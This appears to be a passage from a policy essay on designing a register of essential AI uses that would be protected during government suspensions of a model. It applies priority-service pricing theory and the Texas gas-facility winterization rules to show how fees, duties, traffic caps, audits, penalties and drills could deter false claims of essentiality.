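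Warren raised the first danger in her letter, which pointed to AI executives' close ties with the Trump administration and to donations for the president's new White House ballroom. She was worried about bailouts and offered no proof that the donations had bought anything, but a company with such ties might also hope for a place on a register. The second danger is plausible because a federal judge found in August 2026 that the U.S. government had penalised Anthropic mainly for criticising its views.

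Governments are also large customers. If federal agencies proposed their own uses of ChatGPT for a register, they would be judging a service they had encouraged millions of employees to use and were getting at a discount they would like to keep. An agency head might find it easier to call the service essential than to admit that the agency had no fallback. A public ranking would make such favours easier to spot, and Germany gave up that advantage when it put off its decisions until a shortage.

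## Rules that make a false claim costly

A regulator that waits for the emergency before ranking users, as Germany's did with gas, still has to find out how much each would lose. Users know more about this than officials but may exaggerate. One remedy is to make protection expensive enough that only users with a lot to lose will ask for it.

### How a price can reveal the cost of an interruption

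The idea comes from the theory set out in *Priority Service* (Chao and Wilson, 1987). An electricity company offers every customer the same menu of contracts, and the more expensive ones carry a smaller risk of a power cut. In a shortage, the company first cuts off the customers with the cheapest contracts. Customers' choice of contract reveals how much a power cut would cost them, so they don't have to declare it.

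Gérard and Papavasiliou (2021), in *The role of service charges in the application of priority service pricing*, restate the theory. Each customer picks the contract that gives the highest value of

**r × (v − s) − p**

Here v is what the power is worth to the customer, and r is the probability that the customer receives it. The customer pays p in advance for a place in the queue, and pays s only if the power arrives. A bakery that would lose a day's bread gains more from a higher r than a household that could put off its laundry, so the bakery is willing to pay a higher p.

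The company prices each step up in reliability at what it is worth to the customer who is only just willing to buy it. Customers with more to lose buy that step, and those with less to lose do not. To set the prices, the company needs to know how losses vary across its customers, but not what any particular customer would lose.

Chao and Wilson found that a few classes of contract achieve most of the benefit. They also showed that no customer has to be worse off than under random power cuts if the company shares its excess revenue equally. One practical version uses three colours. Green power is cheap but often interrupted, orange power stops only in an emergency, and red power is expensive and never stops. A household can tag its fridge red and its washing machine green. Similarly, a bank could choose red for its fraud screening and green for its marketing chatbot.

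### An example with a ten-day suspension

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that officials will suspend an AI model for ten days. An unprotected user then loses half a day of service a year on average. Protection is worth $10 million a year to a payment company that would lose $20 million a day, and $1 million a year to a travel agency that would lose $2 million a day. These numbers and those in the examples below are invented.

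If a place on the register costs $4 million a year, the payment company will apply and the travel agency won't. Any cost between $1 million and $10 million would separate them. A duty to maintain a fallback and submit to audits would have the same effect as a fee if it cost as much, and it would also leave the payment company better prepared.

The right cost depends on how likely users think a suspension is. If they put the chance at 1 percent a year, protection is worth only $2 million to the payment company, and a duty costing $4 million would deter both companies from seeking it. There have been too few suspensions for anyone to estimate the chance well.

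A user's losses also change over time. Hanser (2026), in *Resource Adequacy with Renewables and Storage*, points out that a household values the grid less when its battery is full than late in a long spell without wind or sun. An AI service that prepares wages is similarly worth more just before payday. A contract that a user chooses once a year can reflect only that user's average loss.

### Why the highest bidder may not be the essential user

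The theory assumes that the customer who pays for priority is also the one who suffers in a power cut, which often isn't true of AI services. Suppose Larkfield could buy protection for its coding agent, which earns it $30 million a day. Stopping the agent would cost the public only $12 million a day, because many programmers would switch to a rival and pay it instead.

| Applicant | Its own loss per day | Most it would pay per year | Public loss per day |
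|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield, for its coding agent | $30m | $15m | $12m |
| Payment company | $20m | $10m | $20m |
| Travel agency | $2m | $1m | $2m |
| Emergency call centre | $0.1m | $0.05m | $20m |

Larkfield outbids the payment company, although stopping the payment company would do more harm. No single price can fix this, because Larkfield will pay any price that the payment company will pay. The call centre does worst of all, because it would lose only some overtime pay while its callers would bear nearly all the harm. If the price were low enough for the call centre, everyone else would pay it too.

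Officials could instead charge each user for the danger its connection adds. Suppose they expect the danger during a suspension to amount to $500 million a day. The coding agent accounts for 40 percent of that, or $200 million a day, so half a day of suspension a year would cost Larkfield $100 million. Larkfield would not pay that to protect $15 million. Emergency translation accounts for 3 percent, so its charge would be $7.5 million a year, less than the $10 million that protection saves the public. A health ministry could sensibly pay it on the call centre's behalf. But these shares are guesses until an emergency begins. If attackers took over the call centre's account and its share rose to half, the correct charge would be $125 million.

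Who sells the priority also matters. *Gainers and Losers in Priority Services* (2023) finds that when a monopolist sells it, some or even all customers can be worse off, because the seller can take more in revenue than the scheme gains in efficiency. Chao and Wilson's more favourable result depends on sharing the excess revenue with customers. A developer selling its own "never suspended" contracts would have no reason to share it, and could charge the most to hospitals that have no alternative.

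### How Texas tied priority to a duty

Texas is a test case for using duties instead of prices. During the February 2021 power failure, network companies cut power to gas facilities whose fuel the power stations needed. That June the governor signed Senate Bill 3. Under the rules that followed, operators of critical gas facilities that need electricity must send the facilities' details to their electricity company, which then tries to keep the power on. The operators must also prepare the facilities for winter.

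At first, the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas, drafted a rule that critics said would let any operator pay $150 to opt out of the duty to prepare for weather emergencies, according to Transport Topics' *Texas Regulator Closes Draft Gas-Winterization Loophole*. An operator needed only to make what TIPRO, an oil and gas trade group, called a "bare assertion" that its facility was not prepared to operate in such an emergency. Texas Tribune's *Texas senators blast regulator for power grid winterization loophole* (2021) reported that state senators attacked the loophole at a hearing in September 2021, although they had voted for the law that allowed it.

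The commission narrowed the opt-out before companies filed their first forms. *Texas Establishes First of Its Kind Designation of Natural Gas Facilities* (Railroad Commission of Texas, 2021) describes the final rule, which barred the most important facilities from applying for an exception. These included gas processing plants, underground storage sites, large wells and pipelines that directly served power stations. Other critical facilities could still apply, but they had to supply evidence, and the commission could refuse. The commission kept the $150 charge, which its chairman, Wayne Christian, called "just an application fee" that did not guarantee an exception.

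Few companies sought exceptions from the critical designation. In the first filings, in January 2022, 41 companies applied for exceptions for 726 assets, while 438 companies accepted the designation for at least 38,471, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas's *Texas Natural Gas Companies Submit Critical Designations* (2022). The applications covered about 2 percent of reported assets, and the commission had not yet decided how many to grant. The $150 fee is unlikely to have discouraged anyone, because the commission charged it once per operator, however many facilities the form listed. The 41 fees came to $6,150, or less than $9 an asset.

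A later change in the definition probably released far more facilities. In November 2022 the commission raised the daily production that makes a gas well critical from 15,000 to 250,000 cubic feet, and the threshold for gas from oil leases from 50,000 to 500,000. Facilities below the new thresholds no longer had to follow the winter rule, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas (2022). By the end of that winter there were just over 7,000 critical facilities. That count may not cover the same things as the 38,471 assets, but the difference between them is much larger than 726.

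There were good reasons for a shorter list. TXOGA's *New RRC Rules Will Ensure Essential Assets are Designated Critical* (2021), a statement from the Texas oil and gas trade association, had argued that keeping power on at every gas facility would divert it from places that needed it more. Chapa's *Texas oil and gas regulator adopts weatherization rules ahead of winter* (2022) reports that Commissioner Jim Wright wanted to spare family-run companies from rules that could put them out of business.

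According to Baker Botts' *Texas RRC Amends Rule on Critical Designation of Natural Gas Infrastructure* (2022), the commission calculated that the remaining critical facilities produced about 24.5 billion cubic feet of gas a day. It estimated that gas power stations at full output would need about 15 billion and that other demand on the peak day of the 2021 storm was about 9 billion. Together, these figures leave a margin of only about 2 percent, which frozen equipment could quickly use up.

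### A duty that companies could meet on paper

A duty deters false claims only if companies have to carry it out. Each December, Texas operators sign a form stating, under threat of penalties, that they have prepared for winter. E&E News examined the records for the winter of 2022–23 and found that the commission had cited 212 critical facilities for missing the form's deadline and 10 for taking no winter measures at all. Inspectors also found no flares, which burn off excess gas, at five sites whose operators had promised to upgrade them. The commission had announced penalties of up to $1 million, but the fines E&E News found totaled $30,500 for 18 paperwork violations.

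*An Audit Report on Critical Infrastructure Activities at the Railroad Commission* (Texas State Auditor, 2025) reports that 8,732 inspections over two winter seasons found only two violations, both at facilities with no winter protection. The auditors found that the commission had compiled its list of critical facilities properly. But it relied on operators to decide which measures they needed and whether those measures were sufficient, and it accepted their word that staff had been trained.

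The commission replied that one standard would not suit every site and that the low number of violations showed companies were complying. It added that gas production averaged 24.89 billion cubic feet a day during a storm in December 2022, compared with 18.75 billion in February 2021. The Railroad Commission of Texas' *RRC Statement on Winter Weather Response* (2026) said that supplies had stayed stable in another storm that January. This is encouraging, but E&E News noted that the December 2022 storm was neither as cold nor as long as the one in 2021. These figures don't show how much the duty contributed.

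An AI register could have the same weakness. Suppose officials intend a duty to cost $4 million a year, but a user can meet it with a signed statement that costs $50,000 to prepare. The travel agency, which values protection at $1 million, would then apply too.

Texas also shows that a costly duty can drive away users who should stay on the list. The owner of a gas well may lose little in a power cut, while the homes that need the gas lose a great deal. If the duty costs more than the owner would lose, the owner will want to leave the list. Texas therefore refused to let its most important facilities leave. A regulator could likewise register a major hospital's AI use without waiting for an application, and help the hospital pay for the duty.

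### Limiting who can apply and what they can protect

Officials could combine a duty with rules aimed at particular kinds of false claim.

| Rule | False claim it would stop | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only user organisations apply | A developer's claim that its whole product is essential | Paperwork for small organisations | The developer writes the applications |
| Separate access keys | A claim that ordinary requests are part of an essential use | Engineering work for software suppliers | A supplier sends other customers' requests through the key |
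| Cap on protected traffic | A claim that all of a customer's traffic needs protection | Blocked requests when real demand jumps | Customers inflate their traffic before officials set the cap |
| Tested fallback | A claim that no substitute exists | Extra staff or a second supplier | The test takes place on an easy day |
| Audits | A false description of the use or its fallback | Inspectors' time and access to private data | Auditors accept the organisation's own word |
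| Penalties | Deliberate lies that an audit could expose | Honest organisations may be afraid to apply | Fines are smaller than the gain |
| Expiry | A claim that an old use is still essential | Repeated applications | A genuine user misses the deadline |
| Unannounced drills | A false record of successful tests | A real interruption | The organisation fails on purpose |

If only user organisations could apply, Larkfield would have to persuade its customers to claim that they needed the coding agent. Larkfield's sales staff would probably offer to fill in the forms. Officials could look for applications with identical wording and require a manager at each organisation to sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The manager, unlike Larkfield, would know whether the staff could work without the agent.

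A cap works best with a separate key. The call centre makes about 2,000 requests a day, so officials might allow 3,000. On a normal day, its software supplier could still add 1,000 requests from hotels without exceeding the cap. During a flood, 3,000 might be too few, so Larkfield should alert the officials on duty when the key reaches its cap and keep the connection open while they check.

Officials could also cap the protected share of each developer's traffic. Larkfield's emergency translation, fraud screening and grid planning make up about 0.8 percent of its 24.2 million daily requests. A cap of 1 percent would cover all three and exclude the coding agent, which makes 4 million requests a day. Larkfield could raise its allowance by giving away more consumer chat, but it would need about 17 times its present traffic to fit the agent under the cap. But a developer that sold only to hospitals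 would reach the cap almost immediately, so officials would have to allow exceptions. The number of requests is also a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

### When a good fallback weakens the case for protection

A fallback requirement creates an awkward incentive, because a service with a good fallback has less need of protection. Suppose standby interpreters cost the call centre $3 million a year and cut the public loss during a suspension from $20 million to $4 million a day. If suspensions average half a day a year, the interpreters save the public $8 million a year, so they are clearly worth having. But they reduce the value of protecting the AI translation from $10 million to $2 million a year, so a centre that pays for interpreters may lose its place on the register to one that doesn't.

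That decision could be right for the callers, who do not care whether a person or an AI model understands them, as long as one does. But the centre's manager can predict the decision, and so has a reason to cancel the interpreters.

Officials could remove that reason by assessing every applicant as if it had the fallback that a well-run organisation of its kind could afford. Cancelling the interpreters would then gain the centre nothing. During the emergency, officials would have to consider the centre's actual fallback, since callers should not suffer because a manager broke the rules. They could keep translation running and penalise the centre later. This arrangement would fail if managers expected officials to forgive them afterwards.

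A fallback may also cover only part of a suspension. If the interpreters could work extra shifts for seven days, the register could record that translation could stop on the first day but must return by the eighth. The centre would then need protection for three days of a ten-day suspension instead of all ten. Larkfield would have to keep the connection ready, and officials would have to check that it was safe to reopen.

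### Audits, penalties and expiry

Auditors can check some claims without reading anyone's calls. The call centre makes about 20 requests per foreign-language call. If the requests on its key rise from 2,000 to 3,000 a day while the number of calls stays the same, the auditors should ask where the extra 1,000 came from. They would need the centre's own call records, because a supplier hiding hotel requests could also falsify its reports. A clever supplier might still add the hotel requests slowly enough to make the higher figure look normal.

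A fine has to reflect the chance of getting caught. If false protection is worth $15 million a year to Larkfield and an audit has a one in ten chance of exposing it, a fine below $150 million leaves Larkfield better off lying, on average. The Texas paperwork fines averaged about $1,700. But the threat of a $150 million fine might frighten a small clinic away from the register, so the fine should depend on what the organisation stood to gain. Officials could also let applicants correct honest mistakes without penalty before an audit begins.

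Cutting off the offender is a poor punishment when other people depend on the service. If a software supplier has hidden hotel requests by sending them through the call centre's access key, revoking the key would hurt the callers. Larkfield could instead block the hotel requests while officials fined the supplier.

Expiry dates help remove claims that were once true but no longer are. Few organisations will volunteer that their use is no longer essential. Texas requires operators to acknowledge their critical designation twice a year, and the form for exceptions is also due every March and September. But frequent renewal makes missed deadlines more likely. The 212 Texas facilities cited for missing a form were about 3 percent of the critical facilities that winter. If an AI register automatically removed everyone who missed a deadline, and a similar share did so, 30 of every 1,000 users would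 be cut off, probably including some hospitals. Officials should contact the organisation and its regulator before they remove an entry.

### What unannounced drills could reveal

A drill tests what an organisation does more directly than an audit, which mostly tests its records. Officials could switch off the call centre's AI translation for an hour without warning the staff and measure how long callers waited for an interpreter. Because this would put callers at risk, extra interpreters should listen in, and an informed manager should be able to end the drill at once. Some drills would have to last several days, and these could perhaps use simulated calls.

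Drills could also expose hidden traffic, such as coding requests that the bank's 500 programmers send through its protected fraud-screening key. Suppose each programmer makes 20 requests over an eight-hour day. If Larkfield suspended the coding agent for an hour and they all switched to that key, they would add 1,250 requests to that hour's usual 8,300 or so. Larkfield would almost certainly notice a 15 percent rise that began and ended with the drill. But the programmers might take a break instead, and then Larkfield would learn nothing about what they would do in a three-week suspension.

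Managers can game a drill most easily by failing it. If a call centre can prove it needs AI translation by showing that its interpreters are slow, a manager who wants protection has no reason to make them faster. A failed drill should therefore lead to a deadline for fixing the fallback and another unannounced test, but should not improve the centre's place on the register.
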